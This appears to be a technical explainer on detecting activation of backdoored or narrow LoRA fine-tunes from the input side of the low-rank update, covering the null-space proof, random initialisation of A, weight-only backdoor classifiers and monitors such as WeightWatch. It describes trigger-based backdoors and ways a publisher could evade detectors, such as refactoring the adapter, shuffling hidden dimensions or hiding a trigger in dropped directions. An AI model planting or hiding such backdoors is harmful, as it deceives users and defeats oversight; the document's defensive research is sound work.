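# Using the input side of a low-rank update to detect when fine-tuned behaviour activates

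## What a low-rank update reads, and what follows for behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model to a task, a style or a body of facts. When fine-tuning large language models, developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, which they can publish as a separate file for anyone to download and attach. Some additions change the model's answers only in particular circumstances, and whoever downloads one may not know what those circumstances are.

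A low-rank update responds to only a small number of directions in the model's activations, and anyone with the weights can compute those directions without seeing the training data. A detector could therefore measure how strongly a prompt drives them and treat a high reading as a sign that the fine-tuned behaviour is about to appear. It is harder to know how far to trust that sign, because much computation separates the update's response to a prompt from a visible change in the output text.

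### Activations and linear layers

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its result at each token position. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a small network that works on one token position at a time). Both kinds of layer multiply the stream by a matrix to get their input, then multiply their result by another matrix before adding it back. Elhage and colleagues use "read" and "write" to mean only these two matrix multiplications.

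Attention moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one position and adding the result at another. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which form the model's next-token distribution.

The vectors that pass between these operations are the model's activations. They have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A linear layer takes an activation h and returns Wh, where W is a matrix of weights learned in training. W is fixed when the model runs, while h varies across tokens and prompts.

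### The low-rank update

Full fine-tuning retrains every weight in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which keeps W fixed and trains a correction ΔW beside it:

y = Wh + ΔWh, where ΔW = (α/r)BA.

The down-projection A turns the activation h into r numbers, and the up-projection B turns those numbers into a vector that the layer adds to its ordinary output. The constant α/r scales this vector. The rank r is far smaller than the width of W. In GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. With rank 4 on two of the attention matrices, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapter initially adds nothing to the layer's output.

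An insertion site is a single weight matrix in one layer to which an update is attached, and an adapter usually has many. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP layers, normalisation layers and biases unchanged. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting the prompts that trigger hidden behaviour in an adapter, counts the MLP matrices among the common sites too.

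*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes A as a feature extractor and B as a task-specific projector. That is a reasonable first picture, but the survey also covers work in which A kept its random starting values, only B was trained, and performance held up. So the directions an adapter responds to may not be ones that training selected because they mean something.

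### Read subspace and null space

The singular value decomposition makes those directions explicit. It writes any matrix of rank r as a sum of r simple pieces, and applied to an activation h the sum becomes

ΔWh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·h)uᵣ.

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and each σ is a positive gain. Each piece takes the dot product of h with one v, multiplies it by the matching σ, and adds that multiple of the matching u to the output.

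The input directions span the row space of ΔW, here called the read subspace. (The row space of A contains it and can be larger.) The output directions span the write subspace. Any activation perpendicular to all the input directions lies in the null space, the set of inputs that ΔW sends to zero. Every activation splits in exactly one way into a part in the read subspace, called the read component, and a part in the null space. Only the read component affects ΔW's output. The capture fraction is the read component's share of the activation's squared length.

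The length of an activation does not determine whether a rank-one update will respond to it. For example, if activations have three entries and the update has v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and σ = 2, the activation (4, −3, 10) has a dot product of zero with v, so the update adds nothing to the layer's output. The activation (5, 0, 10) has the same length, but its dot product with v is 3, so the update adds 6u and the capture fraction is 9/125, or 7.2 per cent.

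### Backdoored, narrow and conditional fine-tunes

Whether any of this helps depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. A backdoored fine-tune contains a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a shopping assistant might give sensible advice on running shoes until a message contains a certain odd phrase, then recommend a single brand whatever the customer asked. Obidov and colleagues list attacks in which the trigger is instead a whole topic, a stated year, or several keys in different parts of the prompt that work only in combination.

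A narrow fine-tune trains a model on only one restricted kind of data, such as a hotel's replies to booking emails. "Narrow" describes the data, not how widely the model's behaviour changes. The model may adopt a hotel receptionist's tone only when it handles bookings, or also when someone asks for a soup recipe.

A conditional fine-tune trains a model to show a behaviour in some contexts and not in others. For example, a homework helper might give teachers full solutions but give pupils only hints. A backdoor is also conditional, but the practical difference for a detector is that its trigger is rare. A sample of ordinary prompts to the homework helper will include both teachers and pupils, while a similar sample for the shopping assistant will almost never include its backdoor trigger.

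### Four events that are easy to confuse

A prompt can drive the adapter without setting off the behaviour. Four separate things can happen, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

1. The input has a read component: at some insertion site and some token, the activation does not lie wholly in the null space of ΔW.
2. The update's output is large beside the layer's ordinary output: ΔWh is not negligible next to Wh.
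3. The adapted model's next-token distribution differs from the base model's.
4. The trained behaviour appears in the text.

Because the u's are perpendicular, the squared length of the update's output, ΔWh, is the sum of σᵢ²(vᵢ·h)². The output's length is therefore at least the smallest gain times the length of the read component, and at most the largest gain times that length. If the largest gain is a hundred times the smallest, two activations whose read components have the same length can produce outputs whose lengths differ by a factor of a hundred.

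Hu and colleagues compared the query matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers with its rank-4 update. The update was much smaller overall, with a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of 6.91 against 61.95. But the part of the original matrix that runs from the update's input directions to its output directions had a norm of only 0.32, so along this path the update was about 21.5 times as large. They concluded that the update amplifies features that the original matrix contains but does not emphasise. For a rank-64 update, the same comparison gives 3.57 against 1.90, a factor of less than two. Both comparisons use only the weights, so they don't show how the update's output compares with Wh on a given prompt. The rank-4 update would have its full effect on an activation that lay mostly in the read subspace, and would barely change the output for one with only a small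 part of its length there.

Engineers already use the size of the update's output to estimate its importance. LoRA-drop, a pruning method described by Yang and colleagues, scores each layer's update by the squared length of ΔWh over a sample of inputs and keeps separate updates only in the highest-scoring layers. A rough average over a sample is good enough for saving memory, but a detector needs more because it has to be right about single prompts.

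To check whether the distribution has changed, one runs both models on the same text and compares their probabilities at each position. Such a change can easily leave the generated text unchanged. For example, if the probability of the next word falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the model will usually still produce that word. Establishing that the trained behaviour has appeared requires defining the behaviour, generating answers and counting how many show it.

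### A silent update leaves the output unchanged

One connection among the four events has a proof, and it concerns the case in which the read component is zero.

Suppose an adapted model differs from its base model only in having Wₛ + ΔWₛ in place of the weight matrix Wₛ at each insertion site s. Let h(s,t) be the activation that enters site s at token t when the base model runs on a text. If ΔWₛh(s,t) = 0 for every site and every token, the two models give the same next-token distribution at every position of that text.

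The proof goes layer by layer. Both models turn tokens into vectors with the same table, so their residual streams are identical at every token before the first layer. If the streams entering a layer are identical at every token, the first matrices in that layer receive the activations recorded from the base model. Where the adapted model has an update, ΔWh = 0 on these activations, so its output is Wh, the same as the base model's. The layer's next operations (comparing tokens, mixing information across positions, applying nonlinear functions) use the same weights on the same numbers, so they give the same results. Any later insertion site in the layer therefore also receives its recorded activation, and the update there adds zero too. The streams leaving the layer are then identical, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the last. Since the two models share the final matrix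 and the softmax, their output distributions are equal.

The condition has to cover every token because attention passes information between positions, so an update that acts only on the third token can change the prediction at the fortieth. In a model that predicts from left to right, though, the prediction at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so it is enough for the condition to hold on those tokens.

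If the update is inactive on the whole prompt, the first generated token is guaranteed to have the same distribution as it would without the update. Each generated token then becomes an input, so the guarantee extends to later tokens only while the update stays inactive on those inputs too. A model could in principle generate its own trigger partway through an answer, and a detector that scores only the prompt would miss it.

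The activations can come from either model. The base model is the adapted model with the update −ΔW, so the same argument applies to activations recorded from the adapted model. The argument therefore also holds for a monitor that runs while the adapted model is deployed.

The result comes from research on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and tends to lose the earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) states it as a lemma for networks of linear layers with nonlinear functions between them. If the weight update at every training step maps each layer's inputs from earlier tasks to zero, the network's outputs on those tasks don't change. The supplement proves this with the same layer-by-layer argument, repeated for each training step. The repetition isn't needed when comparing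 two finished models, because only the total ΔW matters.

Continual learning and detection use the equation ΔWh = 0 in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues know the old inputs and look for an update that has no effect on them, whereas someone building a detector has the update and looks for the inputs it does not affect. Research on language models has mostly followed the first direction. *AlphaEdit* (2024) imposes the condition on each change it makes to a weight matrix, so that rewriting one stored fact leaves others unchanged. *KUDA* (2026), a method for removing knowledge from a language model, relies on the same condition to protect the model's other abilities. For a three-layer network, *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) gives an update that never changes the outputs on earlier data and can still lower the loss on new data. A model can therefore learn something new without its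 outputs on familiar inputs changing, which is also how a perfect backdoor would behave.

#### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the two models differ only in the low-rank updates. If fine-tuning also trained a bias, that layer's output shifts by a constant vector, whatever the read component is. Retrained normalisation layers, changed token embeddings or a different hidden instruction before the user's text also break the assumption. The original LoRA recipe doesn't train biases, normalisation layers or embeddings, but many later recipes do, so the first thing to check about an adapter file is whether it contains anything besides A and B matrices.

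Some variants break the assumption less visibly. DoRA rescales each column of W + BA to a learned length. The output can therefore change even for an activation h with Ah = 0, because the rescaling also affects W. The proof still applies if ΔW is defined as the new matrix minus the old one, though this difference need not have low rank. If the update is merged into W and the sum is stored at low precision, rounding makes the stored matrix only approximately equal to W + ΔW.

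### Why a read component proves little

The contrapositive of this result gives a necessary condition for a change in behaviour. If the adapted model's distribution differs from the base model's anywhere in a text, then some activation in that text has a read component. The condition is not sufficient, since nearly every activation has a read component, whether or not the distributions differ.

An activation almost always has some component in the subspace that a low-rank update reads. Even a random 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space captures on average 16/4,096, or about 0.4 per cent, of an activation's squared length, which corresponds to a sixteenth of the length itself. The probability that a random subspace captures exactly nothing is zero. Real activations are far from random, and some adapters read directions that are strong in almost every input (always-on updates),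 so actual capture fractions can be much higher or lower.

Attempts to build silent updates on purpose confirm this. Wang and colleagues wanted directions that earlier inputs did not use at all, but judged it unrealistic to expect any and settled for the least-used ones. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, these held between about 0.0003 and 2.3 per cent of the total squared length of the inputs, depending on the layer. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*, agree that an exact null space is unrealistic, and warn that the small disturbances compound, because each one shifts the activations from which the method estimates the next null space. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, build LoRA-style updates from little-used directions and prove that an update's output on any earlier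 input stays below a bound. The bound can be small, but it is above zero and applies to one layer at a time.

*AlphaEdit*'s projection should in theory leave the protected facts untouched through any number of edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the disturbance to them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and found that it was above zero, grew as the edits accumulated, and often exceeded that of older editing methods such as MEMIT. It attributes this to the null space being only approximate. If updates designed to avoid disturbing certain inputs still disturb them this much, an ordinary adapter, trained without that constraint, will almost certainly respond a little to every prompt.

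Adapters might still respond only weakly to inputs unlike their training data. *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) argues this for adapters that teach image generators a character or a style. Its algebra is sound for activations perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to the row space of A, but it also assumes that such activations often come from unfamiliar inputs, which algebra cannot show. The paper's observations support this assumption as a matter of degree, since an adapted model's output stayed closer to the base model's when the prompt lay outside the adapter's domain. But the adapted models also diverged from the base model when there was no text prompt. When a pool of adapters was merged into one model, most of them irrelevant to any given prompt, a standard score for how well the image matches the text fell to about 27, compared with about 35 for the base model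 without adapters. Because many adapters were active together, that drop does not show how much any single one contributed outside its domain.

Even a large output from the update may have no effect downstream. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can write to separate subspaces of the residual stream and never interact, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads erase what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative. The cancellation is exact, for example, when an update to an attention layer's key matrix adds the same vector to every token's key, in a model that does not rotate keys according to position. All the attention scores for a given query token then shift by the same amount. The softmax removes this shift, so the attention pattern and the output stay the same however large the update is. Conversely, a small output from the update can have a large effect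 if it lies in a direction to which later layers are very sensitive.

The base model may also show the behaviour already. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer French questions in French will do so even on prompts where the update contributes almost nothing, because the base model already answered them in French. On such prompts, even a perfect measurement of the update's influence would not predict whether the behaviour appears. A zero read component therefore rules out the update as the cause of the behaviour, but not the behaviour itself, so any fair test has to run the base model on the same prompts.

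Read components are almost never exactly zero, so the proof alone will seldom rule out an effect of fine-tuning on a real prompt. It does show that fine-tuning can affect the output only through the read components at the insertion sites, which anyone with the weights can record. These components vary between prompts in size, position and the sites where they are largest. The remaining question is whether their size or pattern predicts whether the trained behaviour appears.

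## Extracting the read subspace from the weights

Recording read components requires the directions that span the read subspace at each insertion site. These can be computed in a few lines of linear algebra, but they are harder to interpret, because a LoRA adapter's input directions are usually initialised randomly and training may barely change them.

### Forming ΔW

For an adapter that comes as a separate file, ΔW = sBA. The scale s is α/r in standard LoRA but α/√r in rank-stabilised LoRA, a common variant. With α = 32 and r = 16, these give 2 and 8. The scale doesn't affect the read subspace, but it multiplies every singular value of ΔW, so using the wrong one gives the wrong size for the update's output relative to Wh.

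If the developer merged the adapter into the model, or retrained the whole matrix, one has to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to recover the update. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) does this for both LoRA and full fine-tunes. The subtraction needs the right base model, with its hidden dimensions in the same order. Zhong and Raghunathan note that a publisher could defeat the subtraction by shuffling the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions, although the difference from the base weights would then be conspicuously large. They also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, without a base model, and detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

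Merging also loses detail. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If both models use this format, an entry of 0.02 changes only if the update moves it by at least about 0.00006. Subtraction then gives zero for the smallest changes and rounded values for the rest, so the result no longer has exactly rank r. A merged rank-16 adapter should still show sixteen large singular values and a long tail of small ones, unless most of its changes were rounded to zero.

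Some adapters have no ΔW to extract. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives the example of LoDA+, which puts non-linear layers into the adapter, so no single matrix describes its change to the layer for all inputs.

### Getting the singular vectors cheaply

A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million entries, and a full singular value decomposition of it is slow. The two factors of a rank-16 adapter hold only 131,072 numbers between them, and one can work with those directly:

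1. Write B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. This is the QR factorisation, in which the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors and each R is a small r × r matrix.
2. Compute the core M = s R_B R_Aᵀ, which is also r × r. Now ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Take the singular value decomposition M = PΣZᵀ. The singular values of M are the non-zero singular values of ΔW, plus zeros if ΔW has rank below r. The columns of Q_A Z are the input directions v, and the columns of Q_B P are the output directions u.
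4. Discard every direction whose singular value is zero up to rounding error. The remaining v's span the read subspace.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction and credits it to earlier work by Halko and colleagues. The paper mostly needs the singular values, which come from M alone.

Each v belongs to the input space of its own matrix, so the activations have to be taken at that matrix's input. The query, key and value matrices take the residual stream after normalisation. The attention output matrix takes the combined outputs of the attention heads, and the last MLP matrix takes the MLP's hidden layer, which is usually wider than the residual stream. Since the query, key and value matrices in a layer all receive the same activation, one can stack their three updates into one tall matrix and extract a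 joint read subspace of at most 3r dimensions.

### The row space of A against the row space of BA

It is tempting to skip the decomposition and use the rows of A, since A is the factor that touches the input. A small example shows what goes wrong. Let s = 1 and

A = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]], B = [[2, −2], [0, 0]], so BA = [[2, −2, 0], [0, 0, 0]].

The activation x = (1, 1, 0) lies in the row space of A, and Ax = (1, 1). But B subtracts the second number from the first, so BAx = (0, 0) and the update adds nothing. The only direction the update reads is (1, −1, 0)/√2, with a gain of 2√2, or about 2.83. The activation (1, −1, 0) has the same length as x and produces the output (4, 0). Both activations have a capture fraction of 1 when measured against the row space of A.

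The decomposition returns two input directions, (1, −1, 0)/√2 with a gain of 2.83 and (1, 1, 0)/√2 with a gain of zero. The fourth step of the procedure matters here because keeping both directions would give the row space of A again.

Trained adapters rarely contain an exact zero. If the second row of B were (0.01, 0.01), both directions would have non-zero gains, so the read subspace would be the whole row space of A, and x would have a capture fraction of 1 even by the correct definition. But its output would be (0, 0.02), which is 1/200 as long as the output for (1, −1, 0). So one should keep the gains along with the basis for the subspace.

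A second problem with the length of Ax is that it depends on how the update is factored. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ leaves the product BA unchanged but can change the length of the down-projection's output. In the example, the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) give Ax lengths of 1 and 2. If G multiplies the first row of A by ten, the lengths become 10 and 2, which reverses their order, while the lengths of BAx remain 2 and 4. Whoever publishes an adapter can choose G freely, and so can change a score based on the length of Ax without affecting the model's behaviour.

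An orthonormal basis for the row space of A removes this ambiguity, because G doesn't change the row space. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) uses such bases to compare adapters for this reason. The basis still includes any direction that B cancels. Those directions add nothing to the length of BAx, which also doesn't depend on G.

### How many directions to keep

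For a small adapter one can keep every direction with a non-zero gain. With higher ranks, and especially with full fine-tunes, it helps to know how many directions do most of the work. The stable rank gives a quick answer:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁².

The stable rank equals 1 when one direction has all the gain, and r when all the gains are equal. For gains of 10, 5, 1 and 1 it is 127/100, or 1.27. The effective rank gives small gains more weight than the stable rank does. To compute it, divide each singular value by their sum, take the entropy of the resulting fractions and exponentiate it. For the same four gains, the result is about 2.7. A third option is to keep the smallest number of directions that holds a chosen share of the sum of squared gains. In this example, the first two directions hold 125/127 of that sum, or 98.4 per cent.

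All three numbers depend only on the weights, so relying on them could make a detector miss changes in behaviour. If the detector keeps k directions, the missing part of the update's output can be as long as σₖ₊₁ times the length of the activation. For example, suppose the first and third singular values are 10 and 1, and an activation's dot product is 1 with the first direction and 20 with the third. The first direction contributes an output of length 10 and the third an output of length 20, so dropping the last two directions discards most of the update's effect on that input. A backdoor could use one of the dropped directions if its trigger produces an unusually large activation along it. The guarantee that the update has no effect when the detector reads zero also holds only if every direction is kept.

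Singular values can still help identify whether an adapter as a whole is backdoored. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate the update in few directions, since it often encodes a simple mapping from trigger to response. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they computed the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy, the Frobenius norm and a measure of how heavy-tailed the entries of ΔW are. A classifier trained on these twenty numbers separated all 50 backdoored adapters from all 50 benign ones in each of three model families. No single measure did as well. The largest singular value's share, used alone, ranked a backdoored adapter and a benign one in the expected order 75 to 83 per cent of the time, averaged over the four matrices. The experiments covered two simple triggers, the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:",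 and an attacker who was not trying to evade the test. Identifying which prompts matter requires the v's, because singular values carry no information about prompts.

### Why the read directions might reflect the training data

When training updates a whole weight matrix, there is a direct route from training inputs to read directions. Let a layer compute y = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, which gives the output changes that would raise the loss fastest. The gradient with respect to W is the outer product g xᵀ, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of x. Summing over the tokens in a batch, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

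−η Σ g xᵀ.

Every row of the total ΔW is therefore a weighted sum of activations that entered the layer during training. Zhong and Raghunathan give the simplest case, in which gradient descent runs for any number of steps on one fixed input v. The update then has rank one, and v is its only read direction.

The same formula suggests why a backdoor might leave a useful trace in the weights. Suppose the shopping assistant's training data contains each question about running shoes twice, once with the odd phrase and once without, and the answers pull the layer's output in opposite directions, g and −g. Together, the two examples contribute g(x_trigger − x_plain)ᵀ. The part the two activations share cancels, so the update responds to the difference the phrase makes. Real gradients won't be exactly opposite, so some of the shared part will usually remain.

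With a realistic amount of data, the span of the training activations carries little information. A few thousand varied activations are enough to span a 4,096-dimensional space, and then every possible direction is a weighted sum of training activations. The information is in the gains, which are large for directions that recur in training with consistent gradients.

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the rows of the update may not stay in the span of the activations. On its first step, Adam reduces each entry to little more than its sign. For a single token, the update is then proportional to sign(g) sign(x)ᵀ, and its read direction is the pattern of signs in x. The cosine similarity between this pattern and x is about 0.8 if the entries of x follow a bell curve, but much lower if a few entries are very large, as often happens in transformers.

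### LoRA reads its training data through a random projection

LoRA doesn't update the whole matrix, and this weakens the link to the training data. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the gradients of the two factors, which in the notation used here are

∂L/∂B = s Σ g xᵀAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = s Bᵀ Σ g xᵀ.

Because B starts at zero, so does the gradient for A, and A keeps its random starting value A₀ through the first step. B moves by −ηs Σ g xᵀA₀ᵀ. After one step, then,

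ΔW = −ηs² Σ g xᵀA₀ᵀA₀.

This is the full-matrix update multiplied on the right by A₀ᵀA₀, which is roughly a scaled projection onto the span of the r random rows of A₀. Each row of the product is a combination of those random rows, and the training inputs affect only the coefficients.

Suppose a detector uses an update trained on a single activation x and receives a new activation h. The LoRA update's output is proportional to g times the dot product of A₀x and A₀h, which are random r-number summaries of the two activations. The full-matrix update would compare x and h directly, so it would output zero when they are perpendicular. The LoRA update usually still responds, because random summaries of perpendicular vectors are only approximately perpendicular. Its response to such an h is typically about 1/√r of its response to an activation like x, or a quarter for r = 16. The read direction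 is also hard to interpret, because its cosine similarity with x is only about 0.06 for r = 16 and 4,096 inputs, compared with about 0.016 for a random direction.

Later steps mostly follow the same pattern. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) approximates the finished update as the sum of all the full-matrix gradients, each multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀, and treats the result as the ordinary gradients plus noise. This approximation ignores changes in A, which also gets a gradient once B is nonzero. *AltLoRA* (2025) therefore splits each later step into two terms, one from the change in B and one from the change in A. The second term matters for detection because the gradient for A contains the training activations without a random projection.

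That term starts very small. After one step B is proportional to η, so the next change in A is proportional to η², and multiplying by B again makes the effect of that change on ΔW proportional to η³. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) proves a bound of this order and concludes that A acts more as a random perturbation than as a store of knowledge. But a bound for small η may be loose after thousands of steps, so finding out how far A moves requires examining trained adapters.

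The A matrix seems to change little during training. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained adapters for LLaMA2-7B on classification and summarisation. Adapters trained with the same random seed had very similar A matrices even when their tasks differed, while those trained with different seeds had A matrices with little in common, even for the same task. Between the second training step and the end of training, A kept nearly all its directions while B changed a great deal. Zhu and colleagues had found the same dependence on the seed in RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model.

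If two adapters have overlapping read subspaces, the most likely explanation may be that their developers initialised A with the same seed. An overlap is evidence of similar training data only if the starting values of A differed.

### What a frozen A implies

If A hardly changes, training it may be unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues tested this by freezing one factor at random values and training the other. Ordinary rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa-large averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Adapters with only B trained averaged 87.4, and those with only A trained averaged 85.1. *SEQR* (2025) lists several other studies that also suggest A need not be trained, some of which share one A among many adapters.

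One exception is TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary rank-8 adapters reached 87.3 per cent accuracy at the location they were trained on, compared with 79.9 per cent when A stayed frozen. At one of the other locations, the accuracies were 41.4 and 16.6 per cent. Full fine-tuning reached 95.1 per cent at the training location, and Zhu and colleagues describe the dataset as one that low-rank adapters struggle to fit. A random A may be good enough only when the inputs contain the relevant information many times over, so that almost any summary of r numbers retains it.

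Their theory supports this. Suppose that all the training activations lie in an r-dimensional subspace, and let F be a matrix whose columns span it. Take any trained adapter B*A* and nearly any random matrix Q with r rows. Then

B = B*A*F(QF)⁻¹

gives BQx = B*A*x for every training activation x. The new adapter reads through Q, and no training on these inputs could tell the two apart. On other inputs they can differ completely. The second adapter may respond strongly to an activation that has nothing in common with the training data, simply because its r-number summary happens to resemble that of a training activation.

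This is a problem for a detector that uses the capture fraction. If Q is random, training activations have no special tendency to lie in its row space, so their average capture fraction is no higher than that of other activations. An adapter could respond selectively to its trigger and still have ordinary capture fractions on every prompt.

The selectivity would then have to come from B. In the small example, suppose (1, 1, 0) is an ordinary activation and (1, −1, 0) is one that contains the trigger. A gives summaries of equal length for both, and B cancels the first and amplifies the second. The difference shows up in the gains and directions of BA, and in the length of BAx, but not in the row space of A. B receives only r numbers, so if the summaries of ordinary activations span all r dimensions, the only B that maps them all to zero is the zero matrix. A low-rank adapter with a random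 A can therefore make its output smaller on ordinary prompts than on the trigger, but can't make it zero on all of them.

Other evidence also points to B, though less clearly. Ban and Ji had eight clients train on different tasks and pool one of the two factors. Pooling B gave an average score of 66.3 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, and pooling A gave 44.3. *MASA* (2025) reports that the outputs of A are more alike across neighbouring layers than the outputs of BA, and infers that B learns what is specific to each layer. But neighbouring layers already have similar activations, and a random A would preserve much of that similarity, so the finding doesn't show that A learned anything general.

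It is also unclear how specific B is to the task. Zhu and colleagues found that B matrices were similar when the task was the same and differed when it changed, but Ban and Ji found that the similarity between B matrices was fairly stable across tasks and seeds. The two papers use different models, tasks and similarity measures, so both may be right. B determines the write subspace, and two tasks could need similar changes to the output in response to different inputs.

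### Adapters that start from data

Some recipes choose the starting value of A deliberately, and the read subspace may then hold more information about the training inputs. The full-matrix gradient is a sum of terms g xᵀ, so its right singular vectors are combinations of training activations. An A built from these vectors starts inside the span of those activations.

*GoRA* (2025) starts its adapters from compressed gradients. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) aligns the adapter with directions that persist over several steps, because a gradient taken before any training may point in directions that soon stop mattering. LoRA-Pro, one of the methods in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, instead adjusts the gradients of A and B throughout training so that their combined effect stays close to full fine-tuning. The read directions of such adapters would probably resemble training activations more than those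 of ordinary LoRA do, and respond less to unrelated inputs. These methods aim for better task performance, but achieving it doesn't establish that their read directions have these properties.

PiSSA, another variant, takes its starting factors from the top singular vectors of the original weight matrix, so its read subspace initially spans the input directions that the base layer amplifies most, regardless of the fine-tuning data. Ordinary prompts may well have large components in these directions, in which case a high reading is weak evidence that the trained behaviour is active.

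When a recipe starts with a nonzero product B₀A₀, developers usually subtract it from the frozen weights so that the model begins training unchanged. The difference from the original model is then s(BA − B₀A₀), which can have rank 2r, and BA alone gives the wrong subspace. If the starting factors are available, one can place B beside −B₀ and A above A₀, then run the same QR procedure on these larger factors. Otherwise, one has to subtract the original weights from the full fine-tuned weights.

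### Merged models, full fine-tunes and intruder dimensions

A full fine-tune has no factors and no rank limit. Shuttleworth and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, whose residual stream is 768 wide, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the effective rank of the updates was consistently above 400. A read subspace that includes every direction with non-zero gain would then cover most or all of the input space, and nearly every activation would have a capture fraction close to 1. One therefore has to truncate the subspace or weight its directions by their gains.

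The nominal rank in a LoRA adapter's configuration file can overstate the number of directions the update uses. With a nominal rank of 768, the effective rank stayed above 100 when α was twice the nominal rank, but below 50 when α was fixed at 8.

Shuttleworth and colleagues mainly study the complete fine-tuned matrix, W + ΔW. They compare its singular vectors with those of W, and call a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a threshold. Among the vectors with the ten largest singular values in each matrix, LoRA produced many intruders and full fine-tuning almost none. The LLaMA2-7B adapters they studied had intruders at ranks up to 256, but a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. When they froze a random A and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply. According to them, training both matrices produces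 more intruders because multiplying the two exaggerates differences between singular values.

The published algorithm for finding intruder dimensions compares left singular vectors of the whole matrix, not of ΔW. These are output directions, so finding an intruder doesn't identify which inputs drive the update, though intruder dimensions are easy to mistake for read directions. However, if an update has a single direction whose gain is far above every singular value of W, the top right singular vector of W + ΔW will be close to the update's read direction. This may be why Zhong and Raghunathan could sometimes do without the base model, but they didn't test that explanation.

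The intruder experiments include one result about inputs. Fine-tuning had raised the model's loss on text like its original training data, and Shuttleworth and colleagues measured how that loss changed when they reduced the gain of the top intruder in each matrix. For a rank-8 adapter trained to spot duplicate questions, cutting the gain to 70 per cent removed a third of the rise and left accuracy on the task unchanged. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, halving the gain removed a quarter of the rise, and accuracy went up slightly. These components were evidently changing the model's predictions on general text unrelated to the task.

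WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, caught most backdoor triggers in their tests, but it doesn't measure read components. For each layer, it compares the residual stream after the layer with the top 20 left singular vectors of ΔW for the attention output matrix and the top 20 for the last MLP matrix. The paper's summary mentions input activations, but the algorithm uses these output directions. A high similarity can come from the update, but also from the original weights or another layer writing in the same direction. Measuring the read side of the same updates would require keeping the right singular vectors and recording the activations that enter the two matrices.

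## Scoring a prompt: quantity, baseline, position and threshold

Suppose an adapter adds a rank-16 update to seven matrices in each of 32 layers. A 200-token prompt then gives about 717,000 dot products with read directions, which a detector must combine into one read score. Its designer must choose what to compute at each token and site, estimate what ordinary prompts would score, decide which tokens count and whether the adapter is on during recording, and set a threshold. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a real signal or create a false one.

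### Which quantity to compute

The length of Ax requires the least extra computation of the candidates, because a LoRA adapter already computes Ax. But the publisher can change this length by refactoring the adapter. *Direction or Magnitude?* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing A with (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A, apart from a small constant for numerical stability. The new rows form an orthonormal basis, so the squared length of the output divided by the squared length of x is the capture fraction for the row space of A.

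The length of the update's full output, sBAx, takes little more computation, because it equals the length of the vector of r values σᵢ(vᵢ·x). Dividing it by the length of Wx shows how large the update's output is relative to the layer's ordinary output. This ratio can also be high because Wx is small, so the length of sBAx is worth recording too.

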